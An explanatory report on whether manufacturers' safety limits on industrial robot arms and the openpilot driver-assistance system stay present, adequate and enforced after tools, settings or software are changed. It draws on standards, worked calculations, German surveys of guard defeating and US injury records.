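# Whether Safety Limits Survive When Commercial Robots Are Modified

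## What a robot's safety limits are and who can change them

A robot's safety limits restrict how fast it moves, how hard it pushes, where it goes, and what its buyer may use it for. Some are mechanical or electronic. Others are written into software or are behavior a neural network learned in training, and a few exist only in the contract of sale. Many exist because of accidents. In January 1979, an automated one-ton transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) traces today's keep-out zones and sensors back to deaths like his. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, cites an industry estimate that workplaces worldwide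 had more than two million robots by the end of 2018.

Most of these machines are changed after they leave the factory. An industrial arm usually arrives without a hand, so somebody has to add one. *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation*, from SafeWork NSW, the workplace regulator of New South Wales, Australia, covers robots that work beside people. It classes an out-of-the-box robot as an incomplete system until it has a task, a tool and safety equipment. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", on the reasoning that the robot alone does not determine whether an installation is safe.

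A downstream modification is any change to a robot's hardware, settings, software, model or use after it leaves the manufacturer. The term covers routine changes, such as fitting a gripper, as well as deliberately removing a safeguard. The manufacturer's safety limits may or may not remain in place after either kind of change.

The manufacturer designs the robot and first sells it. An integrator builds the robot into a working installation by adding tools, sensors, guards and programs. The owner is the person or organisation that has bought the robot and may change it, and the operator is whoever runs it at a given moment. OSHA notes that some manufacturers and some employers do their own integration, so one company can hold several of these roles.

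### Where a limit can sit

The most durable limits are physical. No program can make a small motor push harder than its construction allows. Hartmann and colleagues report that under the 2025 standard, a Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. Because these robots are so weak, the standard accepts a lower reliability grade for their safety electronics than it requires for everything larger. Brakes are another physical limit, needed so that an arm that loses power does not drop its load on someone.

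Larger robots depend on a safety controller, a separate, specially certified computer or circuit that can slow or stop the machine regardless of the main program's commands. A speed limit is the usual example. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, a risk assessment sets the maximum speed, and the control system stores that limit and continually checks the robot's speed against it. The limit can be constant or vary with the worker's distance from the robot.

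A speed limit can also be set in ordinary software, as a number in the program that tells the arm where to go. In normal operation, the arm moves slowly whether the limit is set there or in a safety controller. But one program may call another with a different speed or acceleration, which OSHA lists as a source of unexpected movement. A safety controller would detect the excess speed, but nothing would if the number in the program were the only limit. OSHA therefore advises that any speed relied on for safety should have its own monitoring function.

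Trained behaviour is the newest layer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and its developers can train it to be careful. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes one such method, SafeVLA. Its developers build risky scenarios, assign points to unsafe events, and adjust the penalty for those events during training to keep the expected total within a set limit. In tests, the total fell while the robot continued to complete its tasks. But because the limit applies to the average, any single run can still exceed it. The same network also holds the robot's skills, so further training to improve them can change how careful the robot is.

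Gao and colleagues use the term "intervention authority" to describe who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. A model's trained habits lack this authority because they only shape the actions it proposes. A safety filter, which is a program between the controller and the motors, has it because the filter passes safe commands and alters unsafe ones. The filter can remain in place when the model behind it changes.

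The terms of sale are the last kind of limit. A manufacturer can use them to forbid something, such as mounting a weapon, even if nothing in the machine prevents it.

### Who can reach each layer

| Layer | Who can usually change it | By what kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Integrator or owner | New tool, heavier load, replaced or removed part |
| Safety controller | Integrator; owner's staff with access rights; manufacturer | New setting, replaced safety software |
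| Ordinary software | Integrator, owner, often the operator; manufacturer | New setting, rewritten program, update |
| Trained model | Anyone who holds a copy that can be trained further; manufacturer | Retraining, update |
| Terms of sale | Manufacturer, by rewriting them; owner, by ignoring them | New use |

Access to a robot's safety settings depends on both technical controls and workplace rules. EU-OSHA recommends clear agreements on who may program, operate and maintain a collaborative robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds requirements such as user authentication where an assessment finds that a cyber threat could become a safety risk.

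The table's entries for the manufacturer and for new use are easy to underrate. A manufacturer may keep some control over a robot after delivery. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes a shift towards "robotics-as-a-service", in which the supplier continues to monitor and update a machine at the customer's site. An update can restore a limit that the owner removed, or loosen one that the owner was relying on. Putting a robot to a new use may leave no technical trace. An arm with unchanged settings and the same program poses a different risk when its owner moves it from a fenced cell to a spot beside a walkway.

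Operators generally have the least technical access to a robot but the most opportunity to physically bypass its safety limits. Hackaday describes a 1984 accident in the United States in which a 34-year-old operator, three weeks after a one-week robotics course, crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. He bypassed the rail's interlocked entrance without changing anything on the machine, and the back end of the robot crushed him.

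### Present, adequate, enforced

A safety limit survives a modification if it is still present, adequate, and enforced. It is adequate if it still prevents the harm in the new configuration, and enforced if someone can detect or correct its loss.

Suppose an integrator installs an arm with a blunt, rounded gripper to hand parts to a worker. The integrator measures how hard the gripper strikes at various speeds, picks a speed at which a knock on the hand causes no injury, and enters it in the safety controller as the limit. A year later, the owner replaces the gripper with a blade so the arm can open cartons, but nobody changes the speed limit. The safety controller still stops the arm if it exceeds the limit, but the limit is no longer adequate because the integrator chose it for a blunt gripper, and a blade can cut the worker at the same speed.

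Experiments show, as the physics predicts, that changing the tool can change the risk of injury within the same range of speeds. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, swung weighted pendulums into pig feet, which resemble human hands, in 720 impacts with three metal shapes. At speeds below one metre per second, and with the lighter of two simulated human arms, a wedge never cut the skin, a thin sheet cut it in 6.3% of impacts, and a pointed tip cut it in 25%. The wedge had an edge, so the study did not test a truly blunt gripper like the one in the example, and pig skin is an imperfect stand-in for human skin.

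Limits on force have the same weakness. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* that the permitted forces and pressures in the standards come from blunt contact. In their drop tests on pig claws, the impacts that cut the skin averaged about 1,280 newtons with a wedge and about 500 newtons with a pointed tip, though both varied widely.

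Lowering the speed limit may make it adequate again for some sharp tools, provided someone calculates the new limit and enters it. Kirschner and colleagues also had a robot drive a screwdriver tip into pig claws backed by a wooden wall at a tenth of a metre per second. In 16 contacts with the bone, the tip left some imprints but no cuts. That is a small number of contacts, and the result may not hold for knives. Still, it suggests that the International Federation of Robotics was too absolute when it held, in a 2020 paper available from the trade association PPMA, that a process with a sharp tool is unsafe no matter how slowly the robot moves.

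The carton-opening arm is most exposed in how its safety limits are enforced. Safety controllers can produce a checksum, a short number computed from the safety settings that changes when any setting does. OSHA recommends comparing checksums to spot altered settings quickly. If the owner had raised the speed limit, the next inspection would show it. Fitting the blade changed no setting, so the checksum matches and the arm passes inspection. OSHA separately advises owners to verify from time to time that the settings are still valid, for instance after a change in the workpiece. That check could catch the blade, but only if someone thinks to do it.

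People may also be unable to act when a well-designed safety limit fails. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence and accidentally started the robot he was trying to repair. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. According to Hackaday, his colleagues did not know this and could only watch until someone shut the machine down.

### What counts as evidence

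The most direct evidence that a limit survived a change is a measurement on the same machine before and after it. For robots that may touch people, OSHA describes listing the parts of the body the robot could strike, measuring the force and pressure of each contact, and comparing the results with the permitted values for that part of the body. The results are strong evidence for the configuration tested but little evidence for the next one. Kirschner and colleagues note that the measurements require costly devices and long production stops whenever the application changes, which gives owners a reason to skip them.

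A controlled experiment varies one thing and holds the rest constant, as the pendulum tests did with tool shape. It can show that the modification caused the difference, and its result may apply to other machines. Its main weakness is usually the small number of trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot with no failures in 20 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence, and near 6% after 50 trials without failure. A short demonstration that a retrained robot behaved well is therefore weak evidence about rare accidents.

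The test setting also matters, especially for trained models. Replaying recorded data takes little effort, but the robot's actions can't change what happens next. In simulation they can, within the limits of the simulated physics. In one comparison of six versions of a robot model, cited by Gao and colleagues, success in simulation correlated strongly with real success (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), while a score computed from recorded data correlated weakly (0.31). The comparison measured task completion, so agreement on safety would need to be tested separately.

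Incident records show that failures can happen outside the laboratory, and they help identify which situations to investigate. Swedish and Japanese studies summarised by OSHA indicated that many robot accidents occur during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, rather than normal operation. Records seldom give an accident rate, because nobody counted the modified machines that hurt no one. The causes can also be disputed. Hackaday's account of the 1984 accident focuses on the worker's decision to cross the rail, while OSHA lists inadequate guarding and a badly placed post as possible causes in a very similar case.

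A design argument is based on how the machine works. Its formal version is the assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each step, which *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) applies to robots with learned components. Design arguments can cover situations too dangerous or too rare to test. "The safety circuit cuts motor power without going through the main computer, so rewriting the main program cannot disable it" is a good argument if the robot is actually wired that way. Modifications tend to undermine such premises. For example, the mathematical guarantees behind many safety filters assume an accurate model of how the robot moves, and a heavier tool can make that model wrong. A design argument made before a modification therefore needs to be checked again afterward, and it is most convincing when backed by a measurement.

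### Operational responsiveness

Safety limits can reduce a robot's operational responsiveness, which is how quickly and how often it can act when needed, and this is much of the reason people change them. Gao and colleagues list measures of responsiveness such as the time from a disturbance to the robot's response, the share of deadlines it misses, its uptime, and the number of human interventions per operating hour. A robot that moves fast but halts every few minutes for a manual restart scores badly.

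Some robots are designed to reduce the time lost to safety measures. When a person steps into the work area, some stop with their motors still powered while a monitoring system checks that they stay still. OSHA notes that they resume sooner than they would after a full power cut. Others run at high speed while the area is empty and slow down as someone approaches. The remaining delays put time pressure on workers, which OSHA counts among the sources of robot hazards because workers who feel rushed to restart a line overlook safety functions and skip maintenance steps.

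## Factory robot arms refitted by integrators

A factory arm arrives without a tool or a task, so its manufacturer cannot determine how safe the finished installation will be. Standard Bots' Thor arm, for example, may be used to stack boxes behind a fence or to hand screws to a person across a bench. *Safety*, a chapter of Thor's manual, describes the arm as "partially completed machinery" and leaves the integrator to calculate how reliable the finished system's safety functions are.

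ISO 10218:2025 divides the work in the same place, with Part 1 covering robots as partly completed machinery and Part 2 covering how they are built into complete systems (ISO, 2025). According to *Warning! Explicit Content*, a Machine Design article on the revision, Part 2 defines a robot application as the tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece, and a robot cell as an application with safeguards that protect people from it. Under these definitions, an owner who swaps the gripper or gives the arm a different part to handle has changed the application, even though the robot is the same.

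The 2025 edition also gives integrators more discretion. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e, according to how rarely they fail dangerously. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The 2011 edition required level d for almost all of them. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, Part 2 now lists nearly every conceivable safety function with its own default level, such as d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from the default, but must then do a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. The safety of a cell therefore depends more than before on the quality of that assessment. The EU published references to both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Since then, companies that follow the two parts have been legally presumed to meet the EU requirements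 those parts cover.

BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the British edition of Part 2. BSI says it covers a cell from design through operation and maintenance to disposal, including misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator". Disabling a guard is highly foreseeable, as the German surveys described below show. Part 2 excludes airborne, medical, military and law-enforcement uses, so it does not apply to drones, surgical robots or armed robots.

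### The limits an integrator can set

Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms that work beside people, builds adjustable limits into its safety system. Its *Configurable Safety Functions* lists ten of these limits.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Joint position and joint speed | How far and how fast each joint turns |
| Speed | How fast the elbow, the tool flange and the tool move |
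| Force | How hard the tool and elbow press when they clamp something |
| Momentum | The moving arm's mass times its speed |
| Power | The mechanical work the arm does on its surroundings |
| Stopping time and stopping distance | How long the arm takes to stop, and how far it travels meanwhile |
| Safety planes | Where the tool, or the tool and elbow, may go: invisible walls in space |
| Tool orientation | The angles at which the tool may point |

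The integrator enters two sets of values for the general limits on movement and force. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* calls these sets Normal and Reduced. The reduced values should always be lower. They apply when the tool crosses a plane that the integrator has drawn, or when an input receives a signal, for example from a scanner on the floor. An arm can then run fast at the back of a cell and slow down at the front, where a person loads parts.

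The stopping limits restrict the arm's speed. If the integrator sets the stopping time to 300 milliseconds, the arm never moves too fast to stop within that time. The safety planes also take stopping distance into account, so the arm slows before it reaches one.

Some of these limits depend on others. The force limits hold at the tool and the elbow, but the three wrist joints can exceed them, even with the limit values unchanged, if the integrator switches off a separate function that caps wrist torque. That function is on by default, but an integrator might turn it off to drive a stubborn screw.

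The speed limit applies only at the elbow, the flange where the tool attaches, and the centres of two tool positions that the integrator defines. If the owner fits a longer tool and nobody enters its dimensions, the new tip lies beyond all of these points. With the wrist turning at half a revolution per second, every extra 10 centimetres of tool can add about 0.3 metres per second to the tip's speed.

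The safety controller also measures positions and speeds relative to the robot's base. If the owner remounts the arm a metre to the left, the safety planes also move a metre to the left, and a plane that used to keep the arm out of a walkway may now run down the middle of it. If the owner puts the arm on a moving cart, the speed limit doesn't account for the cart's speed. In both cases the safety controller still applies the limit, but the limit may no longer be adequate.

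Standard Bots takes a similar approach with Thor, letting the integrator set limits for the whole robot, for a slow mode and for a single step in a program. The lowest limit always applies. The default preset caps the speed of the tool tip at 0.75 metres per second, or 0.5 in slow mode. The company considers this safe for most workspaces that people share with the robot, but tells integrators to assess each installation and pick a lower preset if the load or tool calls for one. It also warns that settings validated for a cell that keeps people out are not safe for one that lets them in, which is easy to overlook when a robot is moved to a new job.

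### Passwords and checksums

Manufacturers put safety settings behind a password or PIN. On Standard Bots' Thor, the safety screen stays locked until someone enters the robot's PIN, and new values take effect only when that person presses a button to apply them. The company then expects the owner to re-test every affected safety function before restarting production.

A PIN will stop a passing operator from raising a speed limit, but it won't stop an integrator from entering the wrong value, and it does little if the whole shift knows the code. In a reader's comment under Hackaday's history of robot accidents, a former summer worker at a metal factory recalls that the machines were fairly modern and had proper safety systems, but the wrong people had the keys to disable them. This is one anecdote, but the survey evidence is consistent with it.

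Anyone who recorded a Universal Robots arm's earlier safety checksum can compare it with the current one to see whether a safety setting has changed. The comparison doesn't show which setting changed, who changed it, or whether the new value is less safe.

A checksum of the safety settings also doesn't cover anything stored elsewhere. Thor detects collisions partly by checking its joint torques for discrepancies, which requires an accurate figure for the weight it is carrying. The integrator enters that weight as a step in the ordinary task program. Standard Bots warns that a wrong figure makes collision sensing worse. If an owner fits a gripper twice as heavy and leaves the old weight in the program, the collision safeguard gets weaker without anyone opening the safety screen.

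All of this evidence is about design and comes from the manufacturers. It shows that an arm can enforce a limit, but it can't show how often integrators choose the right one.

### How far away a person has to be

Some cells have no fence and instead use a laser scanner to slow or stop the arm as someone approaches. This is called speed and separation monitoring, and it is one of the methods Part 2 took from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots. It depends on the protective separation distance, which is the gap at which the system must start to react for the arm to stop before a person can reach it.

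The distance is a sum:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + m

Here v_h is the speed of the approaching person and v_r is the speed of the robot. The reaction time t_r runs from the moment the person crosses the boundary to the moment the brakes act, and t_s is the time the arm then takes to stop. The first term is the distance the person covers during both periods. The second term is the distance the robot travels before it begins to brake, and b is its braking distance. The margin m allows for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches past the boundary before the scanner detects it.

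In an illustrative example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds. The arm is moving towards the person at 1.0 metre per second and stops in 0.3 seconds at a constant deceleration. Its braking distance is half its speed times its stopping time, or 0.15 metres. With margins of 0.2 metres, the separation distance is 1.09 metres.

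If the owner fits a heavier tool, the same brakes need 0.5 seconds to stop the arm. The distance rises to 1.51 metres, mostly because the person has more time to walk while the arm is stopping.

| Part of the distance (mm) | Original tool, 1.0 m/s | Heavier tool, 1.0 m/s | Heavier tool, 0.68 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 640 | 960 | 706 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 100 | 100 | 68 |
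| Robot's braking distance | 150 | 250 | 116 |
| Margins | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,090 | 1,510 | 1,090 |

If the owner changes nothing else, the scanner still triggers when the person is 1.09 metres away. The arm now needs a separation of 1.31 metres to stop before they touch, even with no added margin, so they meet while the arm is still moving at about a quarter of a metre per second. The scanner still works, the speed limit is still 1.0 metre per second, and the safety settings produce the same checksum.

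The owner can fix this by moving the boundary out to 1.51 metres, if there is enough floor space. Otherwise the arm has to slow down. With the heavier tool it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so from a speed v it needs v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres to stop. The formula then becomes 0.25v² + 0.9v + 0.36 = 1.09, which gives a v of about 0.68 metres per second. At that speed a long move takes almost 50% longer. Owners have a reason to put off the calculation, because this is a substantial loss for a cell that repeats the same move all day.

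A stopping-time limit works better than a speed limit with the new tool. If the integrator had set it to 300 milliseconds at the start, the arm would have slowed to 0.6 metres per second with the heavier tool, and the required distance would have been 0.99 metres, inside the existing boundary. This presumably works only if someone has entered the new tool's weight, because the controller has to predict how quickly the arm can stop.

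Real stopping times can be longer than those in the example. Standard Bots says Thor can take up to 600 milliseconds to cut power after an emergency stop, and a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time. A stop command from a tablet or web browser can take 1.6 seconds, depending on the network, in which the same person would cover more than two and a half metres. The company requires integrators to wire any scanner or gate switch needed for this kind of protection to the safety-rated inputs.

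### How often people defeat guards

The arithmetic doesn't help if someone has disabled the scanner or the gate switch. Safety engineers call this defeating a protective device, and the most detailed evidence about it comes from Germany.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied how often protective devices were defeated in metalworking firms, on behalf of Germany's statutory accident insurers. In 2004 they collected 940 short questionnaires, about two thirds of them from insurance inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that 37% of protective devices were defeated, permanently or some of the time. Company safety specialists, who knew their own plants best, put it at just under a third. Both figures are informed estimates rather than counts of devices.

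In the second part of the study, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out, with help from the operator where possible. The resulting 202 cases show how people defeat devices, but not how often, because the inspectors recorded only defeated machines. Most cases involved machining centres, presses, and computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, so the findings apply to robot cells only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close where the guard is a gate with a switch, since robot cells use the same hardware.

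In a common type of gate switch, a metal tongue on the gate slides into a slot in the switch when the gate closes. To defeat it, someone unscrews the tongue from the gate and leaves it in the slot, so the machine runs with the gate open. Switch manufacturers admitted privately that they sold considerably more tongues than switches. Attacks on switches made up 73% of the methods recorded. The average job took about 12 minutes, and three quarters needed no special tool or purchase.

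Only 3.2% of the recorded methods involved changing software, but that figure is a poor guide to a modern robot cell. Apfeld and colleagues note that inspectors were more likely to notice a visible bypass than an altered program, and that programmable safety controllers had only recently become available. An arm with ten adjustable limits also has far more settings that can be changed in software than a 2004 lathe had.

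A newer survey by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, covers all industries. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024) reports the results of an online questionnaire that 839 people, most of them safety specialists, answered between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that protective devices were defeated on 27.2% of machines, with 17.2% defeated temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. Permanent bypasses are more dangerous because they also threaten people who don't know about them.

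The 37% in the older survey and the 27% in the newer one are not directly comparable. The first is a share of devices in metalworking, while the second is a share of machines in all industries, and a machine can have several devices. The newer survey also recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media advertising, so it may have attracted those who already cared about the subject. Still, 57.3% of its respondents thought that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common. Neither survey reports a separate figure for robots.

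### What injury records show

Analyses of US records count injuries by robots directly but have little information about the state of the robot. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, assembled what they describe as the largest set of robot injury claims to date. They searched the state insurer's database for words such as "robot" and "manipulator". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 claims this returned, and 1,076 were kept. About 85% involved only medical costs, with at most a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9%, and 87.1% involved robots on a fixed base.

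Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and claims involving more than a week off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they had no reliable count of workers, so they could not calculate the rate of claims per worker. The insurer's data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

The records have the least detail on modification. Each claim came with an account of one to three sentences, and in 54.8% of cases the reviewers could not tell from it whether the robot was in a cage. The robot was uncaged in 31.2% of cases and caged in 13.9% (150 injuries). The study has no category for whether somebody had opened or bypassed the cage, or for a changed tool or an altered setting.

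Studies of more serious accidents have the same gap. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed with OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, and the typical injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Layne (2023), of the federal institute for occupational safety, used a keyword search to identify 41 robot-related deaths in the US from 1992 to 2017. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, a robot struck the worker in 78% of them, often during maintenance. Hackaday gives at least 61 deaths for a slightly shorter period, so even the number of deaths seems to depend heavily on what counts as a robot accident.

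German robot accident statistics don't separate accidents in which people bypassed a safeguard from those involving failed components or ordinary falls. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) reports a downward trend in the combined total between 2005 and 2012, while the number of installed robot systems grew from 126,000 to about 162,000.

None of these sources separates modified from unmodified machines, so none can show whether modification makes a robot arm more dangerous, or by how much. Nearly every working arm has a tool fitted by an integrator, so in a sense nearly all are modified. A more useful comparison would be between cells that have changed since they were validated and cells that have not. Suresh and colleagues propose recording the robot's model number with each injury, but for this comparison it would help more to record the tool, the state of the guards, and whether the safety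 checksum still matched the one from the day the cell went into service.

### Why people defeat guards, and what reduces it

In the newer German survey, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding as a task for which people most often defeat guards, 52.1% named setting up and adjusting, and 51.1% named repairs. For example, someone who wants to know why a gripper keeps dropping parts has to watch it drop one, which may be impossible if opening the gate stops the arm.

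Speed is the other motive. When Apfeld and colleagues asked for reasons without suggesting any, 43% of the answers concerned working faster, pressure to perform, or raising output. Operators also rated the risk from the defeated device lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. A worker who has used a bypassed machine for months without an accident has little reason from experience to think it dangerous.

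Machines with defeated guards often had no safe way to do the job. Of the 100 machines in the 2006 study with a guard defeated for automatic running, 60 had no safe provision for the manual work operators needed to do. Of 82 with a guard defeated for set-up and similar tasks, 63 had none. A summary elsewhere in that study gives a lower share, 30 to 40%, so the exact proportion is uncertain. In 69% of cases, people who had defeated a guard for a special task did not restore it for automatic running, although most could have done so quickly.

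In one example from the study, a safety limit was too strict. Some computer-controlled lathes had a set-up mode that let the operator work at low speed with the guard open, but the speed was too low for polishing a part with emery cloth. Operators therefore defeated the guard and polished in automatic mode, without the protection of a reduced speed. A somewhat higher limit in set-up mode would have protected them better.

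For robot arms, the most promising remedy is a usable slow mode. A technician who needs to see the fault can work in manual mode at reduced speed, which Part 2 limits to 250 millimetres per second, while holding an enabling switch. Thor's switch has three positions. The arm moves only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard in a panic. Technicians who have this mode and a good view of the gripper have less reason to defeat the gate switch with a spare tongue.

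In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people defeated movable guards such as gates often or constantly, compared with 14.9% for devices that form no barrier, such as light curtains. DGUV attributes the difference to how little these devices interrupt work. An integrator can reduce interruptions further with speed and separation monitoring, which stops the arm only when someone comes close. For such arrangements, Standard Bots says that the slow speed must be safe at the closest distance a person could plausibly reach, and that the arm must not speed up again by itself while someone may still be inside.

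Manufacturers can also make tampering harder, for example by fixing switches and their tongues with screws that nobody can undo. European standards already described this method in 2006, but Apfeld and colleagues concluded that the manufacturers of the machines they examined had evidently not used it, because the bypasses took so little effort. In 19 of the 202 cases, a manufacturer's service or installation technician had shown the customer how to defeat the device. In the newer survey, 21.3% of respondents said that a manufacturer's employees had defeated a guard at a plant they knew, mostly during assembly and commissioning.

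In the newer survey, 72.4% of respondents chose smarter protective devices when asked what would help most, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine or controllers that detect tampering. A clear stand by management came next (66.9%), ahead of guards that are harder to defeat (53.5%) or easier to work with (41.5%). The survey recorded opinions and did not test any of the measures.

The survey does contain some indirect evidence about management. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of the bypass. Where supervisors had tolerated at least one bypass, respondents put the share of defeated machines at 33%, compared with 22.9% where supervisors had not. They reported an accident caused by a defeated guard at 36.8% of the workplaces with tolerant supervisors and 17.9% of the others. Each respondent answered all of these questions, so some of the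 gap may arise because people who look harder know of more bypasses, more tolerant supervisors and more accidents. Still, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022), a short summary of the survey, concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are both easy to use and hard to defeat.

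## openpilot: driver assistance software that users may rewrite

Manufacturers of factory arms put their safety settings behind a PIN, but the American company comma.ai publishes the code that enforces its limits and lets anyone change it. Its product, openpilot, is open-source driver assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes ordinary cars. It runs on a $999 device that an owner can install in about 15 minutes by attaching it to the windscreen and plugging a cable into the connector of the car's front camera. The software uses the device's cameras to monitor the road and sends commands over the car's internal network to the factory-installed steering and brakes. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in a Chinese car-industry magazine, openpilot supports more than 300 models, controlling both steering and speed in some but only steering in others,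 where the factory's cruise control handles the speed.

In 2016 comma.ai's founder, George Hotz, was about to sell an earlier device when NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, threatened daily fines if the company put untested technology on the road. Hotz cancelled the product and released the software's code for free that November, according to Fortune (2017). Anyone can now maintain a fork, an altered copy of the program. One fork, sunnypilot, grew from fewer than 20 users at the end of 2021 to more than 2,500 a month by July 2024, according to sunnypilot's *A New Chapter* (2024). By then people had made over 650 copies of sunnypilot's code, though many of them may never have altered their copy or driven with it.

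### The safety model

openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning that the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai blog post from an earlier generation of hardware, sets out three principles. The driver must always pay attention. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately. And the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. comma.ai's current safety documentation keeps the last two as its main requirements, and calls an alert driver necessary but not sufficient.

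A driver monitoring program supports the first principle. It uses a camera pointed at the driver and sounds an alert when it detects distraction.

A small separate controller called panda enforces the other two. It sits between openpilot's main computer and the car's network, and tracks whether openpilot may control the car. Openpilot has permission once the driver switches on cruise control, and loses it when the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake pedal. Panda then blocks every control command from the main computer. While openpilot has permission, panda still checks each command against fixed limits. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits for speed control as 2 metres per second squared when accelerating and 3.5 when braking. The car also provides some protection, because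 openpilot is supposed to use only the kinds of message that the carmaker designed for driver assistance.

### The case for limits below the part users change

comma.ai wrote the blog post to answer people who asked whether their modifications broke the safety model. Its argument has four premises:

1. The driver is watching, so it is always safe for openpilot to do nothing. Only a wrong action is dangerous.
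2. Every action reaches the car through panda.
3. Panda blocks any command that would leave the driver unable to react or take over.
4. Panda does not depend on the neural network, or on anything else running on the main computer.

If all four hold, a developer can replace the neural network, the screen, the tuning or the sensors and the limits will survive. The post's one condition is that developers leave panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

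This design is attractive for a machine that strangers will modify, because a few numerical limits in a small program are much easier to test than a neural network, and they apply equally to networks trained later. Safety filters for robots use the same idea.

The premise that panda is independent of the neural network is the best supported, because it follows from how the parts are connected. But driver monitoring is an ordinary program on the main computer, part of the software that developers are otherwise free to rewrite. If a fork weakened it, the commands to the car could be identical, and panda would pass them. The argument therefore depends on an attentive driver, but the program that checks for one is outside the protected layer.

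Panda's limits also apply only while panda runs code that contains them, and that code is open source too. The developer of Apilot, a Korean fork, states in its introductory notes that the fork modifies panda's code. Putting the limits in a separate controller prevents people from removing them by accident while improving the steering, but does little to stop someone who deliberately changes them.

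The premise that doing nothing is always safe is the hardest to accept. If a car has stopped in the lane ahead, doing nothing means hitting it unless the driver brakes. Panda can block a bad command but cannot supply one that openpilot fails to send. The blog post acknowledges this and tells drivers never to rely on the car to take or maintain an action.

The braking limit has a similar effect. At 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), a car slowing at 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 90 metres and 7 seconds to stop. A driver who brakes hard, at perhaps 8 metres per second squared, needs about 39 metres. The limit prevents a false alarm from causing hard braking in traffic. It also prevents even a perfect neural network from making an emergency stop through panda, so the driver or the car's own emergency braking must do this.

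### The steering limit in numbers

comma.ai bases its steering limits on two international standards and translates them into a single figure: at the maximum permitted steering, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, the distance moved in time *t* is ½*at*². Setting the distance to 1 metre and the time to 0.9 seconds gives

a = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

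or about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If a fork doubled the permitted acceleration, the time would fall to about 0.64 seconds. It does not fall by half, because it depends on the square root of the acceleration.

| Permitted sideways acceleration | Time to move 1 metre | Sideways movement after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s² (half the limit) | 1.27 s | 0.6 m |
| 2.5 m/s² (comma.ai's limit) | 0.90 s | 1.2 m |
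| 4.9 m/s² (double the limit) | 0.64 s | 2.5 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At comma.ai's limit it would reach the line in about 0.85 seconds, and at double the limit in about 0.6 seconds. A real car would take slightly longer, because its sideways acceleration takes a moment to build up.

A driver holding the wheel may well feel it turn and correct it within 0.85 seconds, but one whose hands are in their lap probably won't. Yet comma.ai advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have", a promise that NHTSA quotes, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). So even if a limit's value stays the same, it can become less adequate because people use the car differently.

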